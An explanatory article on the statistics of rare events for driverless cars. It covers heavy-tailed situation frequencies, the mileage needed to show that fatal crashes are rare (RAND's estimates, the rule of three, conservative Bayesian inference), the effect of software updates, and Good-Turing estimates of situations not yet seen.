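# Statistics of rare events and the data needed to cover a long tail

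## What a long tail is, and the two questions it raises

A long tail is a frequency distribution in which a few kinds of event are common and so many kinds are rare that together the rare ones make up a sizeable share of all events. Statisticians also speak of a heavy tail. Long tails cause problems in many fields. Liu and Feng (2022), in *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles*, mention diagnosing uncommon diseases and testing aircraft collision-avoidance systems. Much of the debate has been about driverless cars, though, and city driving makes a good first example because most people know roughly what it involves and several organisations count the miles driven.

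### From red lights to tornadoes

A city driver meets red lights, pedestrians and double-parked vans on almost every trip. Police cars, fire engines and ambulances on an emergency call come up about once every 100 miles, according to the driverless-taxi company Waymo (2023). Near-crashes and crashes are rarer. An American study followed 100 cars around Washington, DC, for a year and 2 million miles. After excluding incomplete records, *Analysis of factors affecting crash under risk scenarios* counted 760 near-crashes in that study, in which a sudden swerve or hard braking avoided a collision, and 68 crashes, including knocks against fixed objects. This is about one near-crash every 2,600 miles and one crash every 29,000.

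American drivers covered 3.29 trillion miles in 2024 and had 6.18 million police-reported crashes, according to *Overview of Motor Vehicle Traffic Crashes in 2024* (2026) from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator.

| Event | About one in every | One driver, 11,000 miles a year | A fleet, 4 million miles a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active emergency vehicle | 100 miles | twice a week | 40,000 a week |
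| Near-crash | 2,600 miles | four times a year | 1,500 a week |
| Crash of any kind | 29,000 miles | every 2 to 3 years | 140 a week |
| Crash in police records | 533,000 miles | every 48 years | 7 or 8 a week |
| Crash with a non-fatal injury | 2 million miles | every 180 years | 2 a week |
| Fatal crash | 91 million miles | every 8,000 years | one in 23 weeks |

The single driver's mileage is based on Waymo's *How do we prepare for rare and odd situations on the road?* (2015), which equates a little over a million miles with about 90 years of driving by a typical American adult. The fleet's mileage is Waymo's pace in the summer of 2026, as reported in CleanTechnica's *Waymo Shares Stunning Safety Update* (2026). The last column applies the second column's rates to the fleet's mileage, so it does not show crashes that Waymo's cars actually had. Many crashes involve two vehicles, so an individual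 driver's odds are somewhat worse than in the national figures.

Crash counts record outcomes, but nobody keeps a national register of the situations drivers have to respond to. The nearest thing here is *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025), which searched 6.39 million miles of Waymo's driving logs. Software designed to find construction zones, special vehicles, objects in the road and other difficulties picked out 6,888 miles. Human reviewers kept about 30% of that, or roughly 2,000 miles, which is 0.03% of the total. These include a falling scooter and a flock of birds. The percentage is probably too low, because a filter tends to miss unusual situations that nobody thought to include in its criteria.

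Other events are even rarer, and even a large fleet cannot count on encountering them. Waymo (2026) now generates artificial scenes with a tornado, an elephant, and a flooded cul-de-sac with floating furniture, because real roads hardly ever provide many examples of such scenes.

### Types, rates and the Poisson model

The number of kinds of situation depends on how we group them. Here, a situation type is a class of situations that call for the same response, so a learner that has learned the response once can use it in all of them. In 2015, testers at Google's self-driving car project, now Waymo, had people come out of a portable toilet beside the test track, sometimes slowly and sometimes with a leap. For a car that has learned to slow down for anyone who emerges suddenly at the roadside, situations involving the toilet and a parked van belong to the same type.

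Scenes that look alike can also belong to different types. In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, Phil Koopman, an engineer with about 30 years in self-driving safety, compares a pedestrian resting a hand on the pole of a stop sign with a construction worker holding a stop sign on a pole. Any decent set of training data includes people, poles and signs. The car should stop in both cases, but at the fixed sign it should go once the pedestrian has crossed, while at the worker's sign it should wait until the worker turns the sign to "slow". A learner that generalises well therefore faces fewer types than one that must be trained separately on every variant, and nobody can get a definitive list of types just by observing traffic.

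Exposure is the amount of experience, measured in miles, hours, trials or encounters. The failure rate is the expected number of failures per unit of exposure. NHTSA (2026) estimates the rate of deaths on American roads in 2025 at 1.10 per 100 million vehicle miles.

The simplest way to connect rate and exposure is the Poisson model, after the French mathematician Siméon Denis Poisson. It assumes that events strike independently of one another and at a constant rate r. Over an exposure of n, the expected number of events is r times n, and the chance of seeing none at all is

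e^(−rn),

where e is about 2.718. The reasoning behind it is short. If each trial has a small chance r of producing the event, it has a chance 1 − r of passing quietly. The chance that all n trials pass quietly is (1 − r) multiplied by itself n times, which for small r is very nearly e^(−rn).

If an event has a one-in-a-million chance of occurring per trial, a million trials will produce one event on average. The probability that they produce none is about e^(−1), or 37%. The probability of exactly one event is also about 37%, and the probability of two or more is about 26%. With ten million trials, the probability of no events falls to about 1 in 22,000.

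Real events cluster more than this model assumes. A power cut, for example, can put out all the traffic lights in a district at once. The rate may also change with every software update. The model is still the right place to start, partly because the same formula works for situations as well as failures. If r is the frequency of a type of situation, e^(−rn) is the chance that a learner has never encountered that type.

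### Thin tails and heavy tails

Suppose the most common type of situation makes up half of all encounters, the next a quarter, and so on, halving each time. All types beyond the tenth together make up about one encounter in a thousand, and all types beyond the twentieth about one in a million. This is a thin tail. There may be endlessly many types, but their frequencies fall so fast that a learner that has mastered the twenty most common can handle nearly every encounter.

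The usual model of a heavy tail is a power law, in which the k-th most common type has a frequency proportional to 1/k^a. The number a is the tail exponent. If the number of types is unlimited, a must be above 1, because otherwise the frequencies would add up to infinity instead of 1. The closer a is to 1, the heavier the tail. The types beyond the 100 most common make up 0.6% of all encounters at a = 2, about 8% at a = 1.5, and about 60% at a = 1.1. At a = 1.1, the types beyond the 10,000 most common still make up more than a third of a driver's encounters, although each is so rare that most drivers would never see it.

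Mathematicians call a tail heavy if it falls off more slowly than any exponential curve, as every power law does. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues, 2024) uses a similar definition and adds that one therefore cannot neglect the events in such a tail. That conclusion seems too strong on frequency alone, because at a = 2 one can nearly neglect them. The exponent determines what share of events lies in the tail, but people who discuss a "long-tail challenge" usually don't give one. Liu and Feng (2022) complained that the phrase had no clear definition. It is also not obvious that driving follows a power law. A slide in Koopman's 2018 NASA workshop talk, *Software Risk and Autonomy*, showed the real world as a heavy-tailed distribution, but with a question mark after the words.

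### Showing that failures are rare, and meeting what there is to meet

People often confuse two questions about long tails. The first is how much exposure it takes to show that a failure rate is low. The second is how much exposure a learner needs before it has encountered the situations it must handle.

Koopman's talk compares two cases that show how the questions differ. In the first, a car meets a dangerous surprise once per million miles on average, so it meets about 1,000 in a billion miles of testing. These surprises come from just 100 types, each of which occurs once per 100 million miles on average. Every type comes up about ten times during the test, the chance of missing any particular one is e^(−10), and with some luck the engineers fix them all.

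Now suppose the surprises come instead from 100,000 types, each of which occurs once per 100 billion miles. The initial failure rate is the same, and the billion miles still produce about 1,000 surprises. But nearly every surprise is now of a different type, so the engineers see only 1% of the types. Fixing all of those increases the distance between surprises from 1 million miles to only 1.01 million.

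Before the repairs began, counting failures alone could not distinguish these two cars. The types of failure do not matter for demonstrating safety, but they are almost all that matters for covering situations. Koopman's blog post *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018) concluded that a heavy tail of surprises could defeat any development process that consists of driving, failing and fixing. The arithmetic assumes that each repair fixes exactly one type and teaches the car nothing about similar types. A learner that generalises from one surprise to fifty similar ones effectively has fewer types to encounter.

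So a system can pass a test of its failure rate and fail a test of its coverage, or the reverse. If one surprise per million miles were acceptable, the car with 100,000 types of surprise would pass on failure rate even though it had never met 99% of its types of dangerous situation. Another car might practice every type of situation and then drive 100,000 miles without a failure. That record would be weak evidence about its failure rate, because a car that fails once per million miles would also get through that distance without a failure 90% of the time. The research institute RAND estimated in 2016 that demonstrating that a car is as safe as a human driver takes hundreds of millions of miles, and for some purposes hundreds of billions. Full coverage doesn't guarantee a low failure rate either, since a car that has practiced junctions may still mishandle one now and then.

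Waymo's record on real roads shows something of this split. By September 2026 its cars had driven 270 million autonomous miles, and the company estimated that they had prevented 841 crashes with injuries, compared with human drivers (Waymo, 2026), which is evidence about a failure rate. Meanwhile, Shepardson (2026) reported for Reuters that federal investigators were looking into Waymo cars that had passed stopped school buses whose lights were on. Cars can have a good average and still handle a specific situation badly.

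In July 2026 the regulator also wrote to the whole industry, without naming companies. NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department to AV Developers* describes driverless cars that drove into active emergency scenes, blocked ambulances, or failed to recognise flares and traffic cones. In the letter, NHTSA rejects the excuse that such scenes are rare "edge cases". Waymo's figure of one active emergency vehicle per 100 miles supports the regulator's point, although a street full of hoses and flares is presumably much rarer than a passing ambulance and calls for a different response. The learner also has to draw the right lesson from the situations it encounters, and if it doesn't, it can mishandle even common ones.

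### Rare and harmless, rare and deadly

An event's frequency does not measure how much harm it does. In a discussion of *What's hard about long tails* on the internet forum LessWrong, one participant remarks that the big technology companies' software is full of bugs but still creates a great deal of value, because it does not need to be highly reliable. An unsolved tail in such software is an annoyance. On the road, the tail includes fatal crashes, which few people would call negligible even though they were only 0.6% of the crashes in police records in 2024.

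Safety engineers commonly define risk as frequency multiplied by severity. Abrecht and colleagues point out that rare events with severe consequences can therefore carry as much risk as frequent events with mild ones. Suppose that 0.1% of a car's encounters involve situations new to it. If these encounters are, on average, no more harmful than the others, the car's makers can ignore them. If they are a thousand times as harmful, they account for about half of all harm. The share is 0.1% in both cases, so judging the risk also requires knowing which situations make it up.

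Koopman compares severe crashes to a lottery in reverse. Someone who studied a million American Powerball tickets to learn what the lottery pays out would almost certainly never see the grand prize, which has odds of 1 in 292 million and is the main reason most people buy a ticket. Abrecht and colleagues explain that standard machine-learning methods add to the problem by giving every training example equal weight. Engineers have to account for severity themselves, either by weighting severe cases more heavily or by showing them to the system more often than they occur.

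### One driver, a fleet, and many copies

An event that happens once in a million miles happens to a single driver about once in 90 years, so most people never encounter it. A fleet that drives 4 million miles a week encounters it about four times a week. This greater exposure is of little use unless every car benefits from what the others encounter. At Waymo, engineers use what some cars have encountered to write software updates for all of them, which Waymo compares to a driving lesson for one car that teaches the whole fleet. This is pooled experience, the experience of many vehicles or machines combined in one record from which all of them learn.

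Other AI systems can pool experience in the same way. A company can run many instances of one system with the same learned parameters (copies) and train the next version on what all of them encountered. It is debatable whether a thousand copies encounter a thousand times as much that is new, and how much the system learns from each encounter. But the hope that pooling will cover the tail is understandable, because a fleet quickly accumulates several human lifetimes of driving. If every copy's lessons reach all the others, does the tail stop being an obstacle?

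## How much driving it takes to show that a rare failure is rare enough

Pooling miles across a fleet helps answer one of the two questions, whether a failure rate is low. As long as the cars are alike, it doesn't matter which one drove a given mile, so the fleet can add up its miles. The remaining task is to work out how large that total has to be.

### A record without failures

Suppose a car has the same small chance F of failing in every mile, and call R = 1 − F its reliability. If the miles are independent, its chance of getting through n of them without a failure is R^n, as before. Now suppose the car does drive n miles without a failure, and R^n is 5%. A car with failure rate F would produce such a clean record only one time in twenty, and a worse car even less often. Statisticians express this by saying that the record shows a failure rate below F with a confidence C of 95%. In general,

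C = 1 − R^n,

and taking logarithms gives the number of failure-free miles a tester needs:

n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R).

For small F, ln(R) is about −F, and ln(0.05) is about −3, so n is about 3/F at 95% confidence. Equivalently, n trials without a failure put an upper limit of about 3/n on the failure rate. This is the "rule of three", which James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand introduced to doctors in 1983. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, urged surgeons to remember it whenever someone reports a complication rate of zero. A surgeon who has performed an operation 100 times without a death can rule out only death rates above about 3%.

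The 95% means that a bad car would pass the test at most 5% of the time. It is not the probability that a car that passes is good, which also depends on how likely the car was to be good before the test.

### RAND's three questions

By the end of 2015, Google's self-driving cars had covered about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode and had been in 11 crashes, none of them fatal. That was too few miles to compare them with human drivers on injuries or deaths. In *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated for RAND how many miles would be enough. Their benchmarks were the 2013 American rates of 1.09 deaths, 77 reported injuries and 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles. NHTSA estimates the 2025 death rate at 1.10, so the mileages they calculated for deaths are still current.

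They first calculated how many miles without a death it would take to show with 95% confidence that a car's death rate is at most 1.09 per 100 million miles. The formula above gives 275 million. The car industry sometimes accepts 50% confidence for vehicle components, which would reduce the distance to 64 million miles, while 99% would raise it to 422 million.

Kalra and Paddock describe the 275 million miles as a lower bound, since real cars will have some fatal crashes. Even a car with half the human death rate would average 1.5 deaths over that distance, so it would have only a 22% chance of passing a test that allows none.

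Their next question was how far cars must drive before anyone can say what their death rate is, to within 20%. If deaths follow the Poisson model, a count of x deaths typically varies by about √x. The 95% confidence interval around the estimated rate therefore extends by 1.96/√x of that rate in each direction. If this margin is to equal δ, the number of deaths has to be

x = (1.96/δ)².

Estimating the rate to within 20% (δ = 20%) takes 96 deaths, or 8.8 billion miles at the human rate. Halving the margin quadruples the distance, so an estimate to within 5% would take about 141 billion miles and more than 1,500 deaths.

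The last question was how far cars must drive to show that they are safer than human drivers. Here there are two ways to go wrong. A car that is no safer may look safer by luck, and the significance level, usually 5%, caps the chance of this. A car that really is safer may also fail to prove it. The test's power is the chance that such a car passes. If H is the human death rate and λ the car's true rate, RAND's formula is

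n = λ × ((1.645 + 0.842) / (H − λ))²,

where 1.645 corresponds to a 5% significance level and 0.842 to 80% power. For a car with 20% fewer deaths than human drivers, n comes to just over 11 billion miles. Without the 0.842 it would be 5 billion, but then the safer car would have only an even chance of passing.

Kalra and Paddock converted miles into years by imagining a fleet of 100 cars, more than any company had at the time, driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour. That fleet would cover 21.9 million miles a year.

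| What the cars must show | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than human drivers', from a clean record | 275 million miles (12.5 years) | 3.9 million (2 months) | 1.6 million (1 month) |
| Own rate, to within 20% | 8.8 billion (400 years) | 125 million (5.7 years) | 51 million (2.3 years) |
| Rate 20% below human drivers' | 11 billion (500 years) | 161 million (7.3 years) | 65 million (3 years) |

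The number of years depends on the size of the fleet. Kalra (2016), in *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?*, calculated that 10,000 cars would need only about six weeks to achieve the clean record. But a company would then have to put 10,000 cars on public roads before it had shown that they were safe. RAND's question was whether test driving could show this before the cars went on sale, and for deaths it could not.

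Showing that injuries and crashes are rare enough takes far less driving than showing the same for deaths. Their rates can stand in for the death rate if a driverless car's crashes are as likely to kill as a human driver's. But its crashes may be less deadly if the car brakes before most impacts, or more deadly if its rare mistakes happen at full speed, and we can't tell which by counting crashes.

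A regulator can also use a less demanding test, which Kalra and Paddock mention, of "non-inferiority", meaning that the cars are not much worse than human drivers. If the cars really have 20% fewer deaths, and the regulator wants to rule out a rate more than 20% above the human one, the test takes about 3 billion miles by RAND's formula, instead of 11 billion.

### How much safer the cars are

The mileage depends above all on the size of the improvement. If A is the improvement as a fraction, so that λ = (1 − A)H, RAND's formula becomes

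n = 567 million miles × (1 − A)/A².

For a car that causes 5% fewer deaths than the average human driver, the calculation gives 215 billion miles, which Kalra and Paddock call "almost ludicrous". For 80% fewer deaths it gives 177 million miles, which must be too low, because even a perfect car needs 275 million. A car exactly as deadly as the average human driver has about a 15% chance of covering 177 million miles without a death, so even a record with no deaths over that distance can't be significant at the 5% level.

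The error comes from the normal approximation, which replaces the Poisson distribution with a bell curve whose width is estimated from the number of deaths observed. If there are no deaths, the estimated width is √0 = 0, so the upper limit on the death rate is also zero, and a car would count as significantly safer than human drivers after its first mile. Kalra and Paddock state that the approximation requires more than 30 expected failures. The test would involve about 99 expected deaths at an improvement of 20%, but only 30 at about 31% and 0.4 at 80%, and their discussion covers improvements of up to 90%.

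For small numbers it is easy enough to add up the Poisson probabilities directly. Let m = Hn, the number of deaths that human drivers would be expected to have over the same distance. The chance that a car as deadly as a human driver has k deaths or fewer is

e^(−m) × (1 + m + m²/2 + … + m^k/k!).

The record is significant once this probability falls to 5%. That happens at m = 3.00 (275 million miles) with no deaths, m = 4.74 (435 million miles) with one, and m = 6.30 (578 million miles) with two.

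A car with 80% fewer deaths has a 55% chance of passing the test at 275 million miles, a 75% chance at 435 million, and an 87% chance at 578 million. So it needs about 580 million miles for 80% power, more than three times what RAND's formula gives. The table compares the two methods for other sizes of improvement.

| Fewer deaths than human drivers | RAND's formula | Exact Poisson count | Most deaths the cars may have and still pass |
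|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 11 billion miles | 13 billion | about 120 |
| 50% | 1.1 billion | 1.8 billion | 12 |
| 80% | 177 million | 578 million | 2 |
| 90% | 70 million | 435 million | 1 |

Even after the correction, showing a small improvement over human drivers takes slightly more miles than RAND estimated. But hundreds of millions of miles are enough to show that a car is far safer than a human driver, and a large commercial fleet can cover that distance in a few years.

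The tester has to choose the distance in advance, though. Suppose a company checks its record at 275 million miles. If there has been a death, it continues to 435 million miles and then, if necessary, to 578 million, declaring success at the first threshold it meets. A car no safer than a human driver would then have about a 9% chance of passing, instead of 5%.

### A constant rate, independent miles and a known benchmark

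All these figures come from a Poisson model, which assumes that the failure rate is constant and that miles are independent. Neither assumption is quite true. Driving through a dry summer provides little evidence about how a car handles ice. Deaths also cluster, since one crash can kill several people. If every fatal crash killed two, the same death rate would mean half as many fatal crashes, and the test would need 550 million miles without a death.

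Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, think the simple model is an acceptable approximation in many practical cases. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, drop the assumption of independence and let the chance of a failure depend on whether the previous run of the software failed. A system whose failures come in bursts can run for a long time without any, so a long clean record could come from a bad system or a good one. If an assessor takes that possibility seriously, it may eventually undermine the confidence gained from failure-free driving.

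The human benchmark is also uncertain. Kalra and Paddock treated it as a known number, which they acknowledged made their mileage estimates optimistic. The human death rate changes over time, and was 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994. Drivers also fail to report many injuries and crashes. One estimate that RAND used would put the true human rates at 103 injuries and 382 crashes per 100 million miles. A driverless fleet that records every crash, however minor, would look unfairly bad next to the official rate of 190 crashes.

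Random variation in the human figures hardly matters, because with more than 32,000 deaths in a year it is only about half a percent. The choice of which human drivers to compare with matters much more. The national average includes motorcyclists, who die at a rate of about 23 per 100 million miles, as well as drunk drivers and people on fast country roads. If the right benchmark for a city taxi were half the national rate, every mileage in the deaths column would double.

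In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a message to a mailing list of safety engineers, Koopman (2025) points out that companies have an incentive to pick a flattering baseline. For example, a company might compare its own low-risk driving with averages that include high-risk driving. He adds that a good overall rate can hide risk that has shifted from one group of people to another.

### Software that must almost never fail

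Engineers had met this problem long before driverless cars. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered systems such as flight controls, for which the requirement may be a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour flight. At that rate, a single copy of the system would run for about 10 billion hours, or more than a million years, on average before failing. Running 10 copies side by side would reduce the average wait for the first failure to 114,000 years, and running 10,000 copies would reduce it to 114 years. One failure would also be too few for a reliable estimate.

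Butler and Finelli, both at NASA, called a system ultra-reliable if it fails less than once in 10 million hours. Human driving is close to that standard. At 25 miles per hour, 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles is about one death in 3.7 million hours. A large fleet could drive just enough to demonstrate that rate, but the flight-control target is thousands of times stricter.

They also looked for ways to avoid such long tests. One is to repair each fault as it appears and extrapolate the falling failure rate with a reliability growth model. In an earlier experiment, one program's chance of failing on a given input fell from 98% after the first repair to less than 0.1% after the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would meet the flight-control standard after 23 repairs. But each remaining fault causes failures less often than the one before, and finding the 23rd alone would take about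 340,000 years. For the other five programs, finding the last fault would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years.

Another way to try to avoid so much testing is to have separate teams write three versions of a program and let the versions vote. If each fails on one input in a million, and they fail independently, two or more will fail together on about three inputs in a trillion. But this estimate relies on independence. If the target is a one-in-a-billion failure rate, joint failures have to be at least that rare, and showing this by experiment takes as long as testing the whole system. When Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs, joint failures were much more common than if the versions had failed independently. Butler and Finelli concluded that such experiments can expose a false assumption of independence but can't confirm independence for an ultra-reliable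 system.

Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion in the same year by a different argument. Suppose an observer with no opinion about a system's failure rate treats all rates as equally likely, then watches the system run for t hours without failing. The probability that it runs for another s hours without failing is t/(t + s). When s = t, this is one half, so after a thousand years without a failure, the observer can give only even odds of another thousand. Anyone who wants more confidence needs strong evidence from outside the test.

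### Starting from other evidence

Zhao, Strigini and colleagues have worked out what such evidence could contribute. In the Bayesian approach, an assessor begins with a prior, a set of probabilities for the possible failure rates, and updates it as test miles accumulate. But when a test produces no failures, the result depends heavily on the exact shape of the prior, which nobody can really justify.

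Conservative Bayesian inference requires the assessor to state only a few beliefs, such as a probability θ that the car's death rate is no higher than some engineering goal. Many priors fit that belief, and the method uses the one that gives the least confidence that the car beats a required benchmark. If the car has had no deaths, that prior says the car only just meets the goal with probability θ, and otherwise only just misses the benchmark. Each further mile without a death then very slightly raises the probability that the car meets the goal.

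In the paper's main example, the goal is a car 100 times safer than a human driver, and the claim being tested is that the car is at least as safe as one. Being 95% confident in that claim means odds of 19 to 1. An assessor who is already 90% sure that the car meets the goal starts at 9 to 1, so the clean record only has to improve the odds by a factor of about 2.1, which takes 69 million miles. An assessor who is only 10% sure starts at 1 to 9 and needs a factor of 171, which takes 476 million miles. RAND's figure of 275 million miles corresponds to starting at about even odds, although its 95% is a different kind of confidence.

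The saving is real if the prior is sound. But 90% confidence in that goal means being fairly sure, before the road test, that the car will have less than one death in 9 billion miles. Showing this by driving without a death would take about 27 billion miles, so the belief needs other evidence. Zhao and colleagues suggest a separate safety system that stops the car when the main software fails and is simple enough for engineers to verify by conventional methods. The assessor would also consider how often similar systems verified in the same way later turned out to be sound.

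Such a system may well prevent many crashes, but it is less clear that it could prevent 99% of deaths, because it can only stop the car for a danger it detects. The stated belief also never supports a claim that the car is better than the goal, however many miles the car then drives without a failure.

With the same 90% prior, one death raises the requirement from 69 million miles to about 1.6 billion, because the worst prior changes. Under the new worst prior, a car that meets the goal is almost perfect, so a death is very strong evidence that the car is the more dangerous one. It takes a great many miles without another death to outweigh that evidence.

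Some statisticians object to this much caution. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues that it is "better to be candid than conservative", which means using everything one knows to form the prior and then reporting the full range of uncertainty. Treating an upper 95% limit as a best estimate can do harm. After 3 million clean miles, for example, the rule of three gives a limit of 100 deaths per 100 million miles, which is far too high to use in a forecast of road deaths. Zhao and colleagues partly agree, warning that a prior which is cautious for one purpose can be too optimistic for another, so an assessor can't reuse one pessimistic prior everywhere. But the candid approach requires a full prior that someone can defend, and there may not be one for a new kind of car.

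### Does every update restart the count?

Companies often update the software of driverless cars. Koopman writes that each update, which may come every week, could invalidate the experience gathered before it. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) also says that a road test supports a reliability claim only for the version tested, and that every new version needs some road testing of its own. It says that carrying evidence over from older versions is probably infeasible for machine-learning components, because engineers can't explain well enough how the models work.

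If each update restarted the count, a company could not drive enough miles between updates to show that fatal crashes are rare enough. Suppose a fleet drives 4 million miles a week and gets new software every week. Even if no one dies, the rule of three can only put an upper limit of 75 deaths per 100 million miles on each version, about 70 times the human rate. An earlier paper, *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2019), notes that a company would have to redesign the car after a fatal crash, which could make the record of that crash obsolete too.

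Simply adding up the miles of all versions assumes that no update made anything worse. The total still measures how safe the company's cars have been on average. It is a fair guide to the next version if the next update resembles the earlier ones, but not if the company has just replaced the whole driving system.

Zhao and colleagues take a position in between. Suppose the old version has driven 69 million miles without a death, enough for their 95% claim. If the assessor is 100% confident that the new version is no worse, the new version needs no further miles. At 99% confidence, it needs 19 million miles of its own without a death, and at 80% it needs about 170 million.

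The last figure is higher than the 69 million miles the old version needed from scratch because the assessor started with a 90% prior that the old version met the goal. For the new version, the assessor has only the weaker belief that it is probably no worse than the old one. More driving by the old version can even count against the new one, because if the old version's record becomes extremely good, doubt about whether the new one matches it dominates the calculation.

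So a lot depends on whether engineers can justify 99% instead of 80%, and they can't learn that from road mileage. They would have to test the new version, mostly in simulation, on situations that the old one handled.

*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) suggests that old miles lose much of their value as evidence even in the simpler case where the software stays the same. Its example is a car that has operated in a city through autumn and winter and continues into spring and summer. The assessor is 90% confident that the warmer months are no more dangerous. In this example, 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios count for only about as much as 120 summer ones, and adding more winter scenarios soon stops helping. The paper leaves software updates to future work.

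### The cost of waiting for proof

If proof takes so long, it may be better not to wait for it. Nidhi Kalra, who co-wrote the 2016 estimate, and David Groves modeled road deaths over several decades under different policies. According to RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017), introducing the cars early saved more lives in the long run in all 500 scenarios they ran.

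In one scenario, driverless cars go on sale in 2020, when they are 10% safer than the average human driver. They improve to 90% safer by 2035 and account for 80% of all miles after 40 years. By 2070 they have saved 1.1 million lives. In the other scenario, regulators hold the cars back until 2040, when they are nearly perfect. Drivers then adopt them faster, but by 2070 they have saved only 580,000 lives. Much of the gain from starting early depends on the assumption that the cars learn from the miles they drive, so delay also slows their improvement. RAND disclosed that Kalra's husband was president of a company developing driverless vehicles and said he had no influence on the research.

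This is a serious argument against demanding near-perfection, but it assumes that someone knows the cars are 10% safer when they go on sale. By RAND's formula, showing a 10% reduction in deaths takes about 51 billion miles of driving. If the cars were 10% more dangerous, nobody could tell for a long time either, and more people would die in the early years. Kalra acknowledged that there was no accepted way to tell when the cars reach a given level of safety. She also thought a public backlash after a crash could halt the industry, and that the right time to introduce the cars was when they were somewhere between slightly better than average and nearly perfect.

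Early driving can quite quickly expose a car that is very dangerous. A car ten times as deadly as the average human driver would average one death about every 9 million miles, so a fleet that started small would reveal the problem long before it reached 275 million miles. In 2016, Kalra and Paddock recommended a similar approach, with pilot studies before widespread use and regulations that change as the evidence comes in.

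## How fast experience uncovers situations not yet seen

Measuring how much of the tail a car has encountered requires counting types of situations instead of failures. Statisticians have studied such counts since the 1940s, mostly for animal species and words in texts, and their results apply to driving with little change.

### A list of types

In a simple model, each encounter is an independent random draw from a list of all situation types, where type k makes up a share p_k of encounters. After n encounters, the combined frequency of the types a driver has not met is called the unseen mass. It is the probability that the next encounter is of a new type.

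Both quantities follow from the chance of missing a single type. A driver misses type k in all n encounters with probability (1 − p_k)^n, so the expected number of distinct types met is the sum of 1 − (1 − p_k)^n over the whole list. For type k to come as a surprise in the next encounter, the driver must have missed it n times and then meet it, which has probability p_k(1 − p_k)^n. Adding this up over the list gives

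expected unseen mass = Σ p_k(1 − p_k)^n.

After a million encounters, a type that makes up one encounter in a thousand adds practically nothing to this sum, because the driver has almost certainly met it. The driver almost certainly hasn't met a one-in-a-billion type, but it adds only a billionth. A single type adds most when its frequency is about 1/n. Rarer types can still make the sum large if there are enough of them.

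### Good and Turing's estimator

Nobody can compute this sum for real traffic because the true frequencies are unknown. Alan Turing and I. J. Good found a way to estimate it from the record of encounters alone, and Good published the method in 1953. Their estimate is the share of observations whose type occurs exactly once in the record.

Suppose a test car logs 20 difficult encounters. Seven are double-parked vans, five are ambulances, three are roadworks and two are cyclists riding the wrong way. The other three are a loose dog, a fallen branch and a flock of birds. Three of the 20 encounters are of a type seen only once, so the estimated chance that the next encounter is of a new type is 3/20, or 15%.

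*On the Impossibility of Learning the Missing Mass* (Mossel and Ohannessian, 2015) mentions an interpretation that makes this easier to understand. The estimator is the fraction of observations whose type would be new to someone who had seen only the other 19. The dog, the branch and the birds would be new, and the other 17 observations would not.

The driver meets type k exactly once in n encounters with probability np_k(1 − p_k)^(n−1). Summing over all types and dividing by n gives the estimate's expected value, Σ p_k(1 − p_k)^(n−1), which is also the expected unseen mass after n − 1 encounters. On average, then, the estimate is one encounter out of date. With only 20 encounters it is still very rough, since the number of types met exactly once could easily have been one or five.

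The same reasoning works for types the car has already met. The estimated combined frequency of all types seen k times is the number of types seen k + 1 times, multiplied by k + 1 and divided by n. In the example, the dog, branch and birds make up 15% of the record, but their estimated combined frequency is only 2 × 1/20, or 10%. A record tends to overstate the frequency of the rare types it contains, because equally rare types that are missing get no share.

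Lee and Böhme (2024), in *How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen*, used a genetic algorithm to search for better formulas. The formulas it found had a mean squared error about 80% as large as the Good-Turing estimator's, a modest gain over a method that takes one division.

### The unseen mass under a power law

To calculate how quickly experience uncovers new types, we have to assume something about the frequencies. Suppose they follow a power law, p_k = C/k^a, where a is the tail exponent and the constant C makes the frequencies add up to 1.

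After n encounters, the driver has probably met most types with an expected count np_k above 1, and few of those with an expected count well below 1. The boundary lies where nC/k^a = 1, which is at rank

K = (Cn)^(1/a).

The number of distinct types met therefore grows in proportion to n^(1/a).

The unseen mass is roughly the combined frequency of all the types beyond rank K. Replacing the sum of C/k^a by an integral gives C/((a − 1)K^(a−1)). Since K grows as n^(1/a), this falls in proportion to n^(−(a−1)/a), which is the same as

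n^(−(1−1/a)).

Treating K as a sharp boundary gives the right exponents but slightly wrong constants. Samuel Karlin worked out the exact constants in 1967, and *Notes on the occupancy problem with infinitely many boxes* (Gnedin, Hansen and Pitman, 2007) extended his results. For large n, the number of types met is Γ(1 − 1/a) × (Cn)^(1/a), where Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to fractions. The unseen mass is that number divided by a × n. Both formulas hold for almost every long run of encounters, as well as for the average over many runs. They only require the frequencies to approach a power law far down the list.

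| Tail exponent | Types met in a million encounters | Unseen mass | Types met in a billion | Unseen mass | Exposure needed to halve the unseen mass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a = 2 | 1,400 | 0.07% | 44,000 | 0.002% | 4 times as much |
| a = 1.5 | 14,000 | 0.9% | 1.4 million | 0.09% | 8 times |
| a = 1.1 | 350,000 | 32% | 190 million | 17% | 2,048 times |

At a = 1.1, a driver who goes from a million encounters to a billion meets almost 190 million new types, but about one encounter in six is still of a type the driver has never met. Each new type is so rare that having met it barely lowers the chance that the next encounter will be unfamiliar.

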